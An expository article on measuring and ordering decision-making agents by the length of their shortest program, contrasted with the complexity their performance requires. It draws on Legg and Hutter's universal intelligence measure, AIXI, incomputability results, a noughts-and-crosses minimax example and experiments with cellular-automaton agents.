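# Ordering agents by the complexity of the program their performance requires, and the problem of agents that are not programs

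## Agents, performance and the length of programs

The program complexity of an agent is the length of the shortest computer program that acts exactly as the agent does. Agents are usually ordered by how well they perform, but they can also be ordered by program complexity. Two chess players may win equally often although one runs on a page of code and the other needs a library of memorised openings. The concepts of an agent and its score come from decision theory and game theory. The measure of length comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Agents whose behaviour no program can reproduce are a problem for this approach because they have no shortest program to measure. Such agents still have precise mathematical definitions, and one of them is the best possible agent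 by a well-known standard.

### Policies and programs

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a paper that proposes a definition of intelligence for arbitrary machines, describes a game with two moves, up and down, in which a move earns a reward only if it differs from the move before it. A player does best by alternating. One program that does this keeps a single bit of memory and flips it each round. Another counts the rounds and plays up on the odd ones. A third factorises a large number, discards the answer, and then does what the first one does. An opponent could distinguish them only by their speed. All three programs carry out the same policy, which is a rule that gives a move for every situation. Any policy that one program can carry out can be carried out by infinitely many, because a programmer can always add instructions that don't affect the moves.

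In each round k, the agent receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, then takes an action a_k. The history before a_k is the sequence o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…o_k r_k. An agent, or policy, π assigns a probability to each possible action for every history. A deterministic agent assigns probability 1 to a single action for each history.

"Every history" includes histories that the agent's own play would never produce. The rule "play the opposite of your last move" and the rule "play up on odd rounds" earn the same in the alternating game. But if the history has the agent playing up in both of the first two rounds, the first rule plays down next and the second plays up, so under this definition they are two policies. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, notes that one can replace a deterministic agent's past actions with the rule that produced them, so that the policy depends on perceptions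 alone. That convention would count the two rules as one policy. The wider definition is better here because it also covers agents that randomise, whose past moves nobody can reconstruct from the rule.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a work on designing agents for machines with limited computing power, makes the same distinction between an abstract "agent function" and the "agent program" that implements it, and notes that not every function has a program. The paper also requires the program to act in time, which rules out many more policies. Program length does not account for running time, so a program that needs a century per move still counts as short if its text is short.

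### Performance in one game and in many

An agent's performance, V(π), is its score in a stated game. In the Two Coins Game, another example from Legg and Hutter, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the player guesses before they settle whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and each of the other results comes up a quarter of the time. "Always guess 1" therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, the most any policy can average, while "always guess 0" earns an average of 25 cents.

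Whether a longer program does better depends on the games in the test. A player who counts the heads and changes the guess once the coins look biased needs a longer program than one who always guesses 1. With fair coins, the longer program earns no more, and it may earn slightly less if an early run of heads makes the coins look biased. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 per cent of rounds and exactly one head in 18 per cent. The counting player then soon earns about 81 cents a round, while the player who always guesses 1 earns 18.

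Which agent performs better also depends on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that gets a reward of 0.9 in every round with one that averages 0.2 while exploring for 80 rounds and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, and the explorer catches up only at round 640. Discounting settles such cases by multiplying the reward of round i by γ^i, for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. Later rewards then count for less, and the sum over an endless game stays finite. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds ahead counts for about 0.42.

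To score an agent over many games one weights the games and adds up. The game, together with any opponents in it, is the environment, written μ: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every history. The standard example of a score over many environments is the one that Legg and Hutter propose. They take every environment that some program can compute and whose total reward can never exceed 1 (a condition that spares them the choice of a γ), and define

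Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π).

Here V_μ(π) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program. The justification is Occam's razor: an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations, and this weighting rewards agents, on average, for doing so. Researchers in the field still refer to the score, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum without sharp thresholds.

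The K in this formula measures the complexity of the environment, and the formula contains no term for the complexity of the agent. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low Υ because chess is one environment of small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought which rewards scores higher, though its program is probably much shorter. The formula does not penalize long programs either. Legg and Hutter consider the objection that a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers might score well, and reply that they do not care, provided that it works across a wide range of environments.

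K(μ) also does not determine how complex a good agent must be. They imagine an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximal reward whatever the agent does. K(μ) is high for this environment, but an agent that does nothing is optimal in it. The agent's complexity therefore needs a separate definition.

### The reference machine and K(π)

Program length must be measured in some language, and the usual choice is a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a device with a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, and a universal one can simulate any other on any input, given a description of that machine. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) lists Python, C and Lisp among the many systems that compute exactly the same functions, so the reader can think of a programming language instead. The machine chosen for measuring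 program length is called the reference machine, U. On any ordinary choice of U, a string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, a loop that prints 0 a trillion times, while a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself.

Mathematicians first defined this kind of complexity for strings, but it extends to functions. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) gives the complexity of a computable function as the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine compute it. A deterministic policy is a function from histories to actions, and the same definition gives its agent complexity:

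The complexity K(π) of an agent π is the length in bits of the shortest program p such that U, given p and any history h, returns the action π takes at h.

K(π) is the length of the shortest program for the policy π, so it does not depend on which program someone wrote for that policy. A longer program that follows the same policy but also factorises numbers needlessly does not change K(π).

It does depend on U, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits the theorem to Kolmogorov in 1965 and states it for objects in general as well as for strings. Applied to agents, it says that for any two reference machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that

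|K_U(π) − K_U′(π)| ≤ c for every agent π that has a program.

The proof uses a translator, a program q that makes U′ imitate U. Such a program exists because U′ is universal. Let p be the shortest program for π on U. Given q followed by p, U′ behaves as U would when running p, so it computes π. Hence K_U′(π) is at most K_U(π) plus the length of q. (U′ must be able to detect where q stops and p starts. The standard construction ensures this by not allowing any valid program to be the beginning of another.) A translator in the other direction gives the other inequality, and c is the length of the longer translator. The translators depend only on U and U′, so c does not depend on π.

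*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) describes the constant as the length of a LISP program that interprets the other language, and reports that Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to give estimates hundreds of bits apart, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is still enough to reverse the order of two agents whose shortest programs are close in length.

Υ has no comparable protection, because the constant sits in an exponent. A shift of c bits multiplies an environment's weight by 2^c or 2^(−c), and the shift can differ from one environment to the next. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, conceded that changing the reference machine can alter which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors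 and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any computable policy, however foolish, can score as close to the maximum as one likes under some weighting that the formal rules allow. Their weighting favors an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward once the agent departs from it. Anyone who uses Υ to measure performance therefore has to specify the reference machine and ought to defend the choice.

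### Agents that toss coins

Many good policies randomise. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, the safe policy is to show heads with probability one half. A randomising agent still fits the definition, even though no program can print a truly random sequence without outside help, because its policy consists of the probabilities of its moves rather than the moves it happens to make. Legg and Hutter make the same point about environments, noting that the probability measure describing coin flips is computable even though a typical sequence of flips is not.

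A program agent is an agent whose action probabilities a program can compute to any desired precision. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* defines the complexity of a real-valued function as the length of the shortest program that approximates it to arbitrary precision, and K(π) is defined the same way for a randomising agent.

A program that computes a policy's action probabilities can also play the policy if it is given fair coin flips. Suppose it should move up with probability 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary. The program flips coins, reads heads as 1 and tails as 0, and compares each flip with the digit in the same place. The first mismatch determines whether the random number formed by the flips is below 1/3, and the program moves up if it is. This takes two flips on average. Conversely, one can compute the probabilities from a program that plays with coin flips by running it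 on all flip sequences of increasing length and adding up the share that leads to each action. A fixed routine does each conversion, so the two measures of a randomising agent's complexity differ by at most a constant.

### Agents that no program computes

A non-program agent is an agent whose policy no program can compute, even with coin flips. One example uses only the two moves, up and down. Given a list of all pairs of a program and an input, the agent moves up in round n if the program in the nth pair eventually stops on its input, and down if it runs forever. Each move is definite, but a program for this policy would decide which computations stop, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the classic proof that no program can. An agent that randomises can also be a non-program agent because one of its probabilities is a number that no program can approximate to arbitrary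 precision.

A deterministic agent can fail to be a program only in games without a fixed last round. If the game ends after m rounds and has finitely many actions and observations, a finite table can list the agent's whole policy, and some program contains that table. Leike and Hutter (2015) make this observation about AIXI in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

Hutter's agent AIXI maximises Υ, so Legg and Hutter put it at the upper end of their scale. It starts with the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as prior probabilities for all the computable environments it might be in, and revises them as observations and rewards come in. Before each move it considers every possible course of future interaction and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The definition doesn't specify how to break ties between equally good actions, so strictly it picks out a family of policies. Leike and Hutter proved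 that none of these policies is computable, whichever universal machine is used, because a computable environment could simulate a computable AIXI and give low rewards for the actions it chose.

People and animals are a separate case, called here agents without source code. Legg and Hutter rightly count a human pressing keys as an agent, since the person's choices follow some probabilities given the history. Nobody has written those probabilities down as a program, but that doesn't prove that no such program exists. For AIXI, this has been proved. K(π) is the length of the shortest program for π, and AIXI has no program, although Legg and Hutter cite a two-page description of it.

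## Deciding what to order: the agent's own complexity or the complexity its performance requires

Every program agent has a value of K(π), so one can line program agents up from the shortest program to the longest. People who discuss the complexity of agents often have a different number in mind: the length of the shortest program that would do as well as the agent, whatever moves it makes. For a performance level x, this required complexity is

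k(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program whose performance is at least x.

Agents with equal scores share the same k(V(π)), while their values of K(π) can lie thousands of bits apart.

A poster on a web forum, who was writing a paper on how complicated intelligence is, introduced a time-limited version of k(x). The poster used k(x, y) for the length of the shortest program that scores at least x on Legg and Hutter's measure when allowed to run for y steps. Raising x can only disqualify programs and raising y can only admit them, so k(x, y) never decreases as x rises and never increases as y rises. The poster expected k(x, y) to become small for large y at any score a program can reach.

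### Why the second axis cannot be required complexity

For performance levels x ≤ x′, every program that scores at least x′ also scores at least x. The shortest program that scores at least x therefore cannot be longer than the shortest that scores at least x′, so k(x) ≤ k(x′). For agents π and ρ, this means that if V(π) ≤ V(ρ), then k(V(π)) ≤ k(V(ρ)).

So an order by required complexity never contradicts the order by performance. It can only lump neighbours together. Suppose a language had just four programs, each the shortest for its own policy:

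| Program | Length K | Performance V | Required k(V) | Excess K − k(V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| D | 25 | 9 | 25 | 0 |

B outperforms C, but both have a required complexity of 14, because B is also the shortest program that scores at least 4. Ordering agents by required complexity therefore gives the same order as their scores, except that agents with different scores can tie. A graph of performance against k(V(π)) would be a staircase with every agent on it.

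A second axis that adds information has to be K(π) itself or the excess complexity, K(π) − k(V(π)). Given V, each determines the other. The shortest program for π scores V(π), so K(π) ≥ k(V(π)) and the excess is never negative. With K on the horizontal axis and V on the vertical axis, the staircase is the edge of the possible region. A, B and D lie on the edge, C lies to the right of it, and no agent can lie to the left.

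*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies to a Twitter user who mixed up an agent's own complexity with the complexity its performance requires. He argued that no program can write a more intelligent successor, because a program that predicts the world better must be more complex, and no program can write one more complex than itself. As one commenter points out, the limit on writing holds up to a constant, because "run the old program, then run what it wrote" is itself a program for the successor. But better prediction doesn't require more complexity. A predictor that reasons well may need only a short program, while a bad one can make errors so irregular that they take many bits to specify. Another commenter gives the example of a program that stores a hundred data points about a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. A program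 that computes the parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity predicts better and can be shorter.

The Twitter user treated the complexity of one program as the least complexity at that program's level of performance. Some commenters, reading him more charitably, took him to assume that the first program lies on the edge of the possible region. A better successor would then need a program at least as long, though not necessarily longer, since two programs of equal length can have different scores. But most programs do not lie on the edge, as another comment notes, and there is little reason to expect the first one people write to do so.

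### A worked example: noughts and crosses

*Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) counts 5,478 distinct positions in noughts and crosses. The first player has to choose a move in 2,423 of them: 1 at the start, 72 after two moves, 756 after four, 1,372 after six and 222 after eight. A table that names one of the nine squares for each of these positions takes 2,423 × log₂ 9 bits, or about 7,700. Numbering only the free squares reduces this to about 4,100 bits, because a position with three free squares then takes log₂ 3 bits and a position with one takes none.

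The alternative is to work the move out. The method, called minimax, appears in a few lines on lecture slides from Pomona College. It scores every finished game and then works backwards. On the player's own turn a position is worth as much as the best position that can follow it, and on the opponent's turn as much as the worst. A complete player fits into seven lines of Python:

```
L=7,56,448,73,146,292,273,84
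M=[1<<i for i in range(9)]
def f(a,b):
 if any(b&l==l for l in L):return -1
 return max((-f(b,a|m)for m in M if not m&(a|b)),default=0)
def g(a,b):
 return max((m for m in M if not m&(a|b)),key=lambda m:-f(b,a|m))
```

The squares are numbered 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, so a single sum can record any set of squares. L lists the eight winning lines. The player to move holds the squares in a, and the opponent those in b. The function f gives the value of a position to the player to move: −1 if the opponent has completed a line, 0 if the board is full, and otherwise the best value that any free square leads to. The minus sign in front of f switches from one player's point of view to the other's. The function g picks the best square, taking the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie.

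The program's text has fewer than 250 characters, which is less than 2,000 bits at eight bits a character. Turning a history into a and b needs a few more instructions, but so does looking the position up in a table. If we ran the program on all 2,423 positions and stored its answers in a table, the table player would make the same moves as the minimax player. The two are therefore one policy with one K(π), which is roughly 2,000 bits at most with Python as the reference machine. The 7,700 bits are only the length of the table. Sweigart (2025), in *My First Tic-Tac-Toe Program*, gives a more extreme example, made as a joke, with over 5,100 lines of if statements where an ordinary program needs fewer than 100. A script generated those lines, and the script plus an instruction to run its output is a far shorter program for the same policy.

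In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah uses the same pair of players to argue that they do differ. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly and the table player loses to almost anyone. Whether this makes them two policies depends on what they can observe. If they observe the rules in force, they respond differently to some histories and were different policies from the start. If they don't, somebody has to edit the minimax program, and the edited program is a new agent. Even when the histories include the rules, the table player's behavior is not complex. It keeps playing the old game well, and the seven lines above would do the same with an added instruction to ignore the announced rules.

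A player can also have a much higher K without performing any better. Suppose performance is the result a player can guarantee against every opponent. Lomont found tables that never lose for every kind of opening, with 22 entries for a centre start, 30 for a corner and 51 for an edge, so a player can guarantee a draw from any of the nine opening squares. In a match of 10,000 games, a player could therefore choose each opening square from a fixed list, continue by minimax, and do as well as the plain minimax player whatever the list contains. There are 9^10,000 possible lists, or about 2^31,699, and each gives a different policy. Fewer than 2^n programs are shorter than n bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand gives a player with K below 31,680 bits. The required complexity of this performance is still only about 2,000 bits or less, so nearly all of these players exceed it by more than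 29,000 bits.

A player that breaks ties at random does not need those bits. *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* describes a minimax player that picks at random among the best moves. A short program can compute this player's policy, which gives each of those moves the same probability.

Whether the openings tie depends on how one defines performance. In Lomont's tournament, a table of 96 entries and a full game tree each played 100,000 games as first player against an opponent who moved at random. Neither lost a game, but the tree won 96,844 and the table won 95,777. As second player, the table won 85,070 games and the tree won 77,579. If performance is the number of wins against a random opponent, moves that minimax treats as equal can earn different scores, so the player with the list may no longer tie with the plain one.

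Performance can also collapse while the program hardly changes. Replacing "max" with "min" in the last line of the code keeps the text the same length but makes the player pick the worst move in every position. It then loses to the original program in six moves. The two players take, in turn, the top left square, the centre, the top middle, the top right, the middle left and the bottom left, which completes a diagonal for the original program. The shortest programs for the two policies are probably also about equally long, since both have to contain the rules and the search.

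A player who always takes the lowest-numbered free square would have lost exactly the same game, and its program is much shorter because it needs no search and no list of winning lines. The deliberate loser therefore probably has a large excess complexity. Excess complexity is not the same as unused code, since this player uses all of its instructions to evaluate every position correctly and then uses the result to lose.

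### Performance over many games

All this assumes that performance is one number. Over several games, an agent has a profile of scores, V₁(π), V₂(π) and so on. One agent dominates another if it scores at least as well in every game and better in at least one. Dominance leaves many pairs of agents unranked, whereas weights, such as those in Legg and Hutter's Υ, would combine each agent's scores into a single number.

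*Universal Intelligence* describes a game that rewards a player for changing moves. We can compare it with a game of 10,000 rounds that rewards the player for matching a fixed list of ups and downs generated by coin tosses. The player can tell from the first observation which game it is in. One agent alternates in both games, so it does perfectly in the first and matches about half the list in the second. Another agent always plays "up" in the first game, which earns it almost nothing, but matches the whole list in the second, so neither agent dominates the other.

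Required complexity can also be defined for profiles. Let k(v₁, …, vₙ) be the length of the shortest program that scores at least vᵢ in game i, for every i. The earlier proof still works. If one profile is at least as high as another in every game, then every program that matches the higher profile also matches the lower one, so the lower one cannot require more bits. This means that k never reverses a dominance ranking. It also compares agents that dominance leaves unranked, because it is defined for every profile that some program can match. A program of a few dozen characters matches the alternating agent's profile. Matching the other profile takes about 10,000 bits for most lists, because the list can be recovered from any program with a perfect score in the second game. If the program is told after every move that it has earned the reward, its moves reproduce the list.

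An agent's place in the order is a number of bits, and it need not match anyone's view of which agent is better. If only the first game matters, the agent that knows the list is nearly worthless, but it still ranks higher.

A game in *Let's look for coherence theorems* (Valdes, 2023) makes this plainer. The forum post tests the claim that any player who fails to maximise expected utility is using a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would do at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In Valdes's counterexample, nature hides an integer. The player either refuses to bet or names an integer, losing if it is the hidden one and winning otherwise. No bet dominates refusing, because each bet loses in one state. But refusing does not maximise expected utility. Suppose winning is better than refusing by a, and losing is worse by b. Naming an integer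 with probability p of being the hidden one gains (1 − p)a − pb on average, which is positive whenever p is below a/(a + b). Some integers must have a probability that low, because the probabilities of infinitely many integers add up to 1.

Program length ranks the strategies in this game. Refusing takes a very short program, and naming a typical number around a million takes about 20 bits more than naming a very small one. Ranking the profiles by required complexity gives the same order, because the only way to win in every state except n is to name n. But all the numbers play the same role in the game, so a player who has no idea which one nature has hidden has no reason to prefer 3 to 1,048,573.

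Complexity also comes up in the comments on Valdes's post. One commenter expects undominated strategies to concentrate around utility maximisation as the environment becomes more complex, and later limits this claim to preferences that are simple compared with the world. Valdes suggests measuring a game's complexity by the length of the shortest Python program that implements it, and notes that this excludes games no program can compute. These proposals concern the complexity of the game, the preferences, or the strategies a game makes possible, and none of them orders agents by the length of their programs.

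Elsewhere in the same debate, a commenter asked in passing whether agents that avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility might be more complex. Such an agent can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule requires memory, but it adds only a fixed number of instructions to the program, however many refusals the agent has to remember, so the difference in K would be small.

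### The case against a second axis

The obvious objection to ordering agents by their own complexity is that only results matter. Legg and Hutter made this point about giant look-up tables, and somebody who wants a player that never loses at noughts and crosses gains nothing from knowing that one candidate contains 31,700 bits of favourite openings. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky adds that no closed system can raise its own Kolmogorov complexity unless it has a source of true randomness. A program may build increasingly elaborate structures in memory, but the same short program still generates all of them. He questions whether an agent needs more Kolmogorov complexity to be more effective in the world.

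A commenter on *Contra Anton* calls the notion a red herring, because an intelligent program learns from what it observes. An interpreter that runs any program it finds in its data has a fixed complexity, but its behavior can be as complex as the data allow.

The point about learning is correct, and the definition of K(π) already allows for it. Whatever the agent learns reaches it through the history and adds nothing to K, which counts only what the agent brings to the first round. Suppose the coin-toss game runs through its list of 10,000 moves a hundred times. An agent that starts without the list can play up for the whole first pass, note which rounds paid, and match every entry after that. It earns about 995,000 rewards out of a million. An agent that starts with the list earns all million, but for most lists its program takes about 10,000 bits. The two agents' results differ by only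 half a per cent, but their complexities distinguish the agent that began with the list from the one that learned nearly everything it knows about it.

Campolo, in a forum post of July 2020 that builds on Shah's essay, gives a more ambitious reason to care about K, which is that a short description is a sign that an agent has a goal. Even given the data that describe an environment, a table that assigns an arbitrary action to each possible observation takes a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of observations. An agent trained by rewards to leave a maze, with a small penalty on every square except the exit, has a much shorter description. The training method and the rule for recognising the exit describe its whole policy, and this description stays the same length when the maze grows. A commenter asked how this applies to a chess program whose billion-byte network was trained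 by 50,000 bytes of code. Program length ignores running time, so the program can train the network before it makes its first move. K is therefore at most about 50,000 bytes, provided that any random numbers used in training come from a fixed generator.

The argument does not work in reverse. An agent that always takes action A has an extremely short program but, as a reader of the post objected, no real goal. Campolo agreed and suggested that such an agent lacks a goal because it does nothing to ensure that it can keep taking action A. K also does not measure how hard an agent pursues its goal. Campolo's example is an agent that picks at random from the best few options instead of always taking the best one. It takes hardly any more bits to describe but performs somewhat worse.

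So a low K cannot identify a good agent, or even a purposeful one. To that extent, the objection that only results matter is right, and if a score covers everything we want from a player, we should not choose between two players by program length. But a score usually leaves something out. For example, the player with the list of openings guarantees the same result as the plain minimax player in all 10,000 games, but an opponent preparing for its first moves has to know the list.

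## Estimating the complexity of a program agent

An upper bound on K(π) is easy to get, because K(π) is at most the length of any program that carries out the policy π. Exact values and lower bounds are much harder to get, and for most agents getting them is impossible.

### From an agent to a number

Two agents are comparable only if they receive and return the same things, so the first step in estimating an agent's complexity is to specify both. The noughts-and-crosses program in the previous section receives two sums, which record the squares each player holds, and returns a square. A player that receives a photograph of the board would also need code to recognise the marks, so its program would be much longer even if it chose the same squares.

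The next step is to choose the language, including its version and any libraries, preferably before looking at the agents' programs, because a choice made afterwards can favour one of them. The step after that is to write or obtain a program for the policy. The noughts-and-crosses program has 242 characters, or 1,936 bits at eight bits per character.

The program can next be shortened to 1,694 bits if the reference machine reads seven-bit text, because all its characters belong to the 128-character ASCII set. It uses only 42 different characters, so encoding each in six bits would save another 242 bits, but the decoder would then need a 294-bit list of those characters, which would make the total longer. The total for any compressed program must include the decompressor. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) treats a compressed file as a program made up of the decompressor and the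 data. For long programs the decompressor is a small part of the total, but *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) warns that no lossless compressor gives reasonable results on very short strings.

The result is an upper bound, K(π) ≤ 1,694 bits, for Python at seven bits a character with the stated inputs and outputs. Upper bounds alone cannot rank two agents by complexity. If the bound for another player is 5,000 bits, that player may be more complex, or its programmer may have done less to shorten the program.

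### Why no algorithm returns K

No cleverer method can replace these upper bounds with exact values in general. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the proof for strings, and it carries over to agents. Take a game with the moves up and down. For every finite list x of moves, let π_x be the agent that plays the moves in x in order and then plays up forever, whatever it observes. Suppose an algorithm M returned K(π_x) for every x. A programmer could then write this program:

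A program goes through the lists in order of length and uses M to compute K(π_x) for each list x. It stops at the first list for which K(π_x) is greater than B, and plays as π_x.

The search must end, because the lists produce infinitely many different agents and only finitely many programs have B bits or fewer. Suppose M and the search instructions together take 10,000 bits, and let B be 11,000. Writing B in a form that marks its own end takes about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits, which is fewer than 30. The whole program therefore has at most 10,030 bits, yet it carries out a policy whose shortest program has more than 11,000. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. If M were longer, a larger B would produce the same contradiction, because the number of bits needed to write B grows far more slowly than B.

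The same argument applies to lower bounds. Shen (2015) proves in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that any algorithm that returns only correct lower bounds has a ceiling that those bounds never exceed. Vitányi (2020) adds in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that any algorithm that gives a value for the complexity of infinitely many strings must get some of them wrong.

Upper bounds are easier to compute, at least for strings. One can run every program up to a certain length for t steps, note the shortest that has printed the string, and increase t. As Vitányi shows, the result eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has. The same method works for an agent in a game with a fixed number of rounds and finitely many moves and observations, because the agent's whole policy fits in a finite table.

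In an endless game even this fails, because no finite test can show that two programs agree on every history. Consider an agent that plays up in every round while it runs some computation in the background, one step per round. If the computation ever stops, the agent starts on a long random list of moves; otherwise it plays up forever, and its K is tiny. A method whose upper bounds always converged to K would eventually produce that tiny value whenever the computation ran forever, and so would detect every computation that never stops, which no algorithm can do. An upper bound for an agent in an endless game therefore requires a proof that the short program makes the same moves as the agent.

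### Long tables that nobody can certify

Suppose somebody tosses a coin a million times and builds an agent that plays the results. As with the lists of opening squares, there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences, so the chance that this agent has a program shorter than 999,980 bits is less than one in 2^20, or about one in a million.

This argument covers the lists as a group and proves nothing about the particular list on the table. A theorem of Gregory Chaitin shows that a formal theory, such as standard set theory, cannot prove that a particular list's complexity is above a certain limit, assuming that everything the theory proves is true. Suppose M in the program above is replaced with a search through the theory's proofs for a statement of the form "K(π_x) is greater than B". If the search succeeded for a large enough B, a short program would again carry out a policy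 that has no short program. Shen estimates that the limit is no more than about 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and language. The complexity of the million-toss list is almost certainly above 100,000 bits, but set theory cannot prove it. A related exercise in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* shows that a theory can identify only finitely many programs as the shortest for their output.

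The person who tossed the coins still has good reason to think the table incompressible, but someone who finds the same table inside an agent has much less. The table might contain the binary digits of π, which look random to an ordinary compressor but come from a short program. Vitányi describes a working assumption that everyday data contain no such mathematical constructs and that a good compressor finds most of their regularities. That seems reasonable for letters or weather records, but it is riskier for agents, because a program often generated their tables.

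There is also a partial workaround for finite tables, which Vitányi reports. An algorithm can produce a list of candidate programs that always includes one whose length is within a constant of the shortest. The list's length grows with the square of the table's length, so a million-bit table would need roughly a trillion candidates, and the algorithm does not identify which of them is close to the shortest.

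### When a second language reverses the order

Suppose that in language A the shortest program for agent P is 1,200 bits long and the shortest for agent Q is 1,500. Language B is the same except that every program starts with one extra bit. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the rest as an A program. If it is 1, the machine puts a particular 610-bit routine in front of the rest and runs the result as an A program.

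Suppose Q's shortest program in language A begins with that routine, while the routine would not shorten P's program. In language B, P takes 1,201 bits and Q takes at most 1 + 890 = 891, so their order is reversed. Practical languages are like B in this respect, since they come with ready-made routines for sorting, arithmetic and text, and any of these can shorten the program for one agent but not another.

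How large must a difference be to survive such a change? Say that moving from A to B adds at most a bits to any agent's complexity and removes at most b. Then

K_B(Q) − K_B(P) ≥ (K_A(Q) − b) − (K_A(P) + a) = K_A(Q) − K_A(P) − (a + b).

A difference greater than a + b therefore cannot reverse. In the example, a is 1. To imitate B, an A program must contain the routine and a few more instructions, say 650 bits in all, so b is 650. The 300-bit difference was too small to be safe, but if Q had taken 2,000 bits in A, it would still have been at least 149 bits above P in B. Any difference above 2c is safe if one knows only a single constant c for both directions, such as the one the invariance theorem supplies.

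*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that c can be arbitrarily large in practice. Anyone can design a language that puts a handful of agents in any order, by assigning them the codes 10, 110, 1110 and so on and putting a 0 in front of every other program. In 2010 the mathematician Markus Müller tried to remove this freedom by giving less weight to computers that are hard for other computers to emulate. According to his abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, the weights he needed do not exist, and the reason suggests that every other attempt must fail too.

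Statements about the long run avoid this problem. An agent that plays a typical coin-toss list of n moves has a complexity of about n bits, while the player who alternates between up and down has the same short program for every n. As n grows, the difference exceeds any constant, so the list players eventually become more complex in every language, and the choice of language only affects how large n has to be. With P and Q there is no n to increase, so the constant can decide their order.

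Vitányi makes a similar complaint about a popular method that estimates the complexity of very short strings by counting how often small Turing machines print them. The estimates are below about 20 bits, but the theorem behind the method holds only up to a constant that he puts at well over 100 bits.

### Two thousand small agents

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, applied the whole procedure to a large sample of agents. He wanted to measure an environment's difficulty by the complexity of the policies that do well in it.

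His environments are elementary cellular automata. Each is a ring of 21 cells containing 0s and 1s, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its content and that of its two neighbours. He used four of the 256 possible rules, numbers 184, 110, 122 and 164. The agent occupies one cell and observes three bits from its surroundings. It then stays or moves one cell left or right, and it keeps, swaps, clears or sets the content of its cell. After the automaton updates, the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 for nearby 1s. A 1 in either adjacent cell adds a quarter, a 1 in either of the next two cells adds an eighth, and so on.

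The policy language has six instructions. Two move a pointer back and forward through the record of past observations. The other four add either 1 or the bit under the pointer to one of two counters, which determine the move and the change to the cell. An empty program stays put and changes nothing. A program that adds 1 to the first counter once and to the second three times always moves right and sets the cell to 1. Every program in this language stops, so the language is not universal.

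Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 random programs of 1 to 20 instructions, about 95 of each length, and added 100 agents that act at random. Each agent played for 300 steps. A simplifier removed instructions that have no effect, such as a step back followed by a step forward, though it did not find every possible simplification. He then compressed each program with a standard Lempel-Ziv routine and subtracted the compressed size of an empty string. The resulting complexities range from 0 to 20, measured in instructions of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits each.

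Each agent started from the same ring of alternating 0s and 1s in the "fresh" runs, and from the ring the previous agent had left in the "chained" runs. He repeated the chained runs with 9,500 programs. The table gives the best reward in each sample and the lowest complexity among the agents that achieved it.

| Rule | Fresh, 1,900: best reward | Complexity | Chained, 1,900: best reward | Complexity | Chained, 9,500: best reward | Complexity |
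|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.97 | 3 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 110 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.74 | 7 | 0.81 | 15 |
| 122 | 0.77 | 6 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 164 | 0.54 | 11 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.50 | 7 |

Hernández-Orallo concludes that the complexity of the best policy is not a robust measure. For rule 110, for example, the larger sample contained a better policy, which raised the target from 0.74 to 0.81 and the complexity needed to reach it from 7 to 15. If the target is fixed, adding policies to a sample can lower the estimate of required complexity but cannot raise it.

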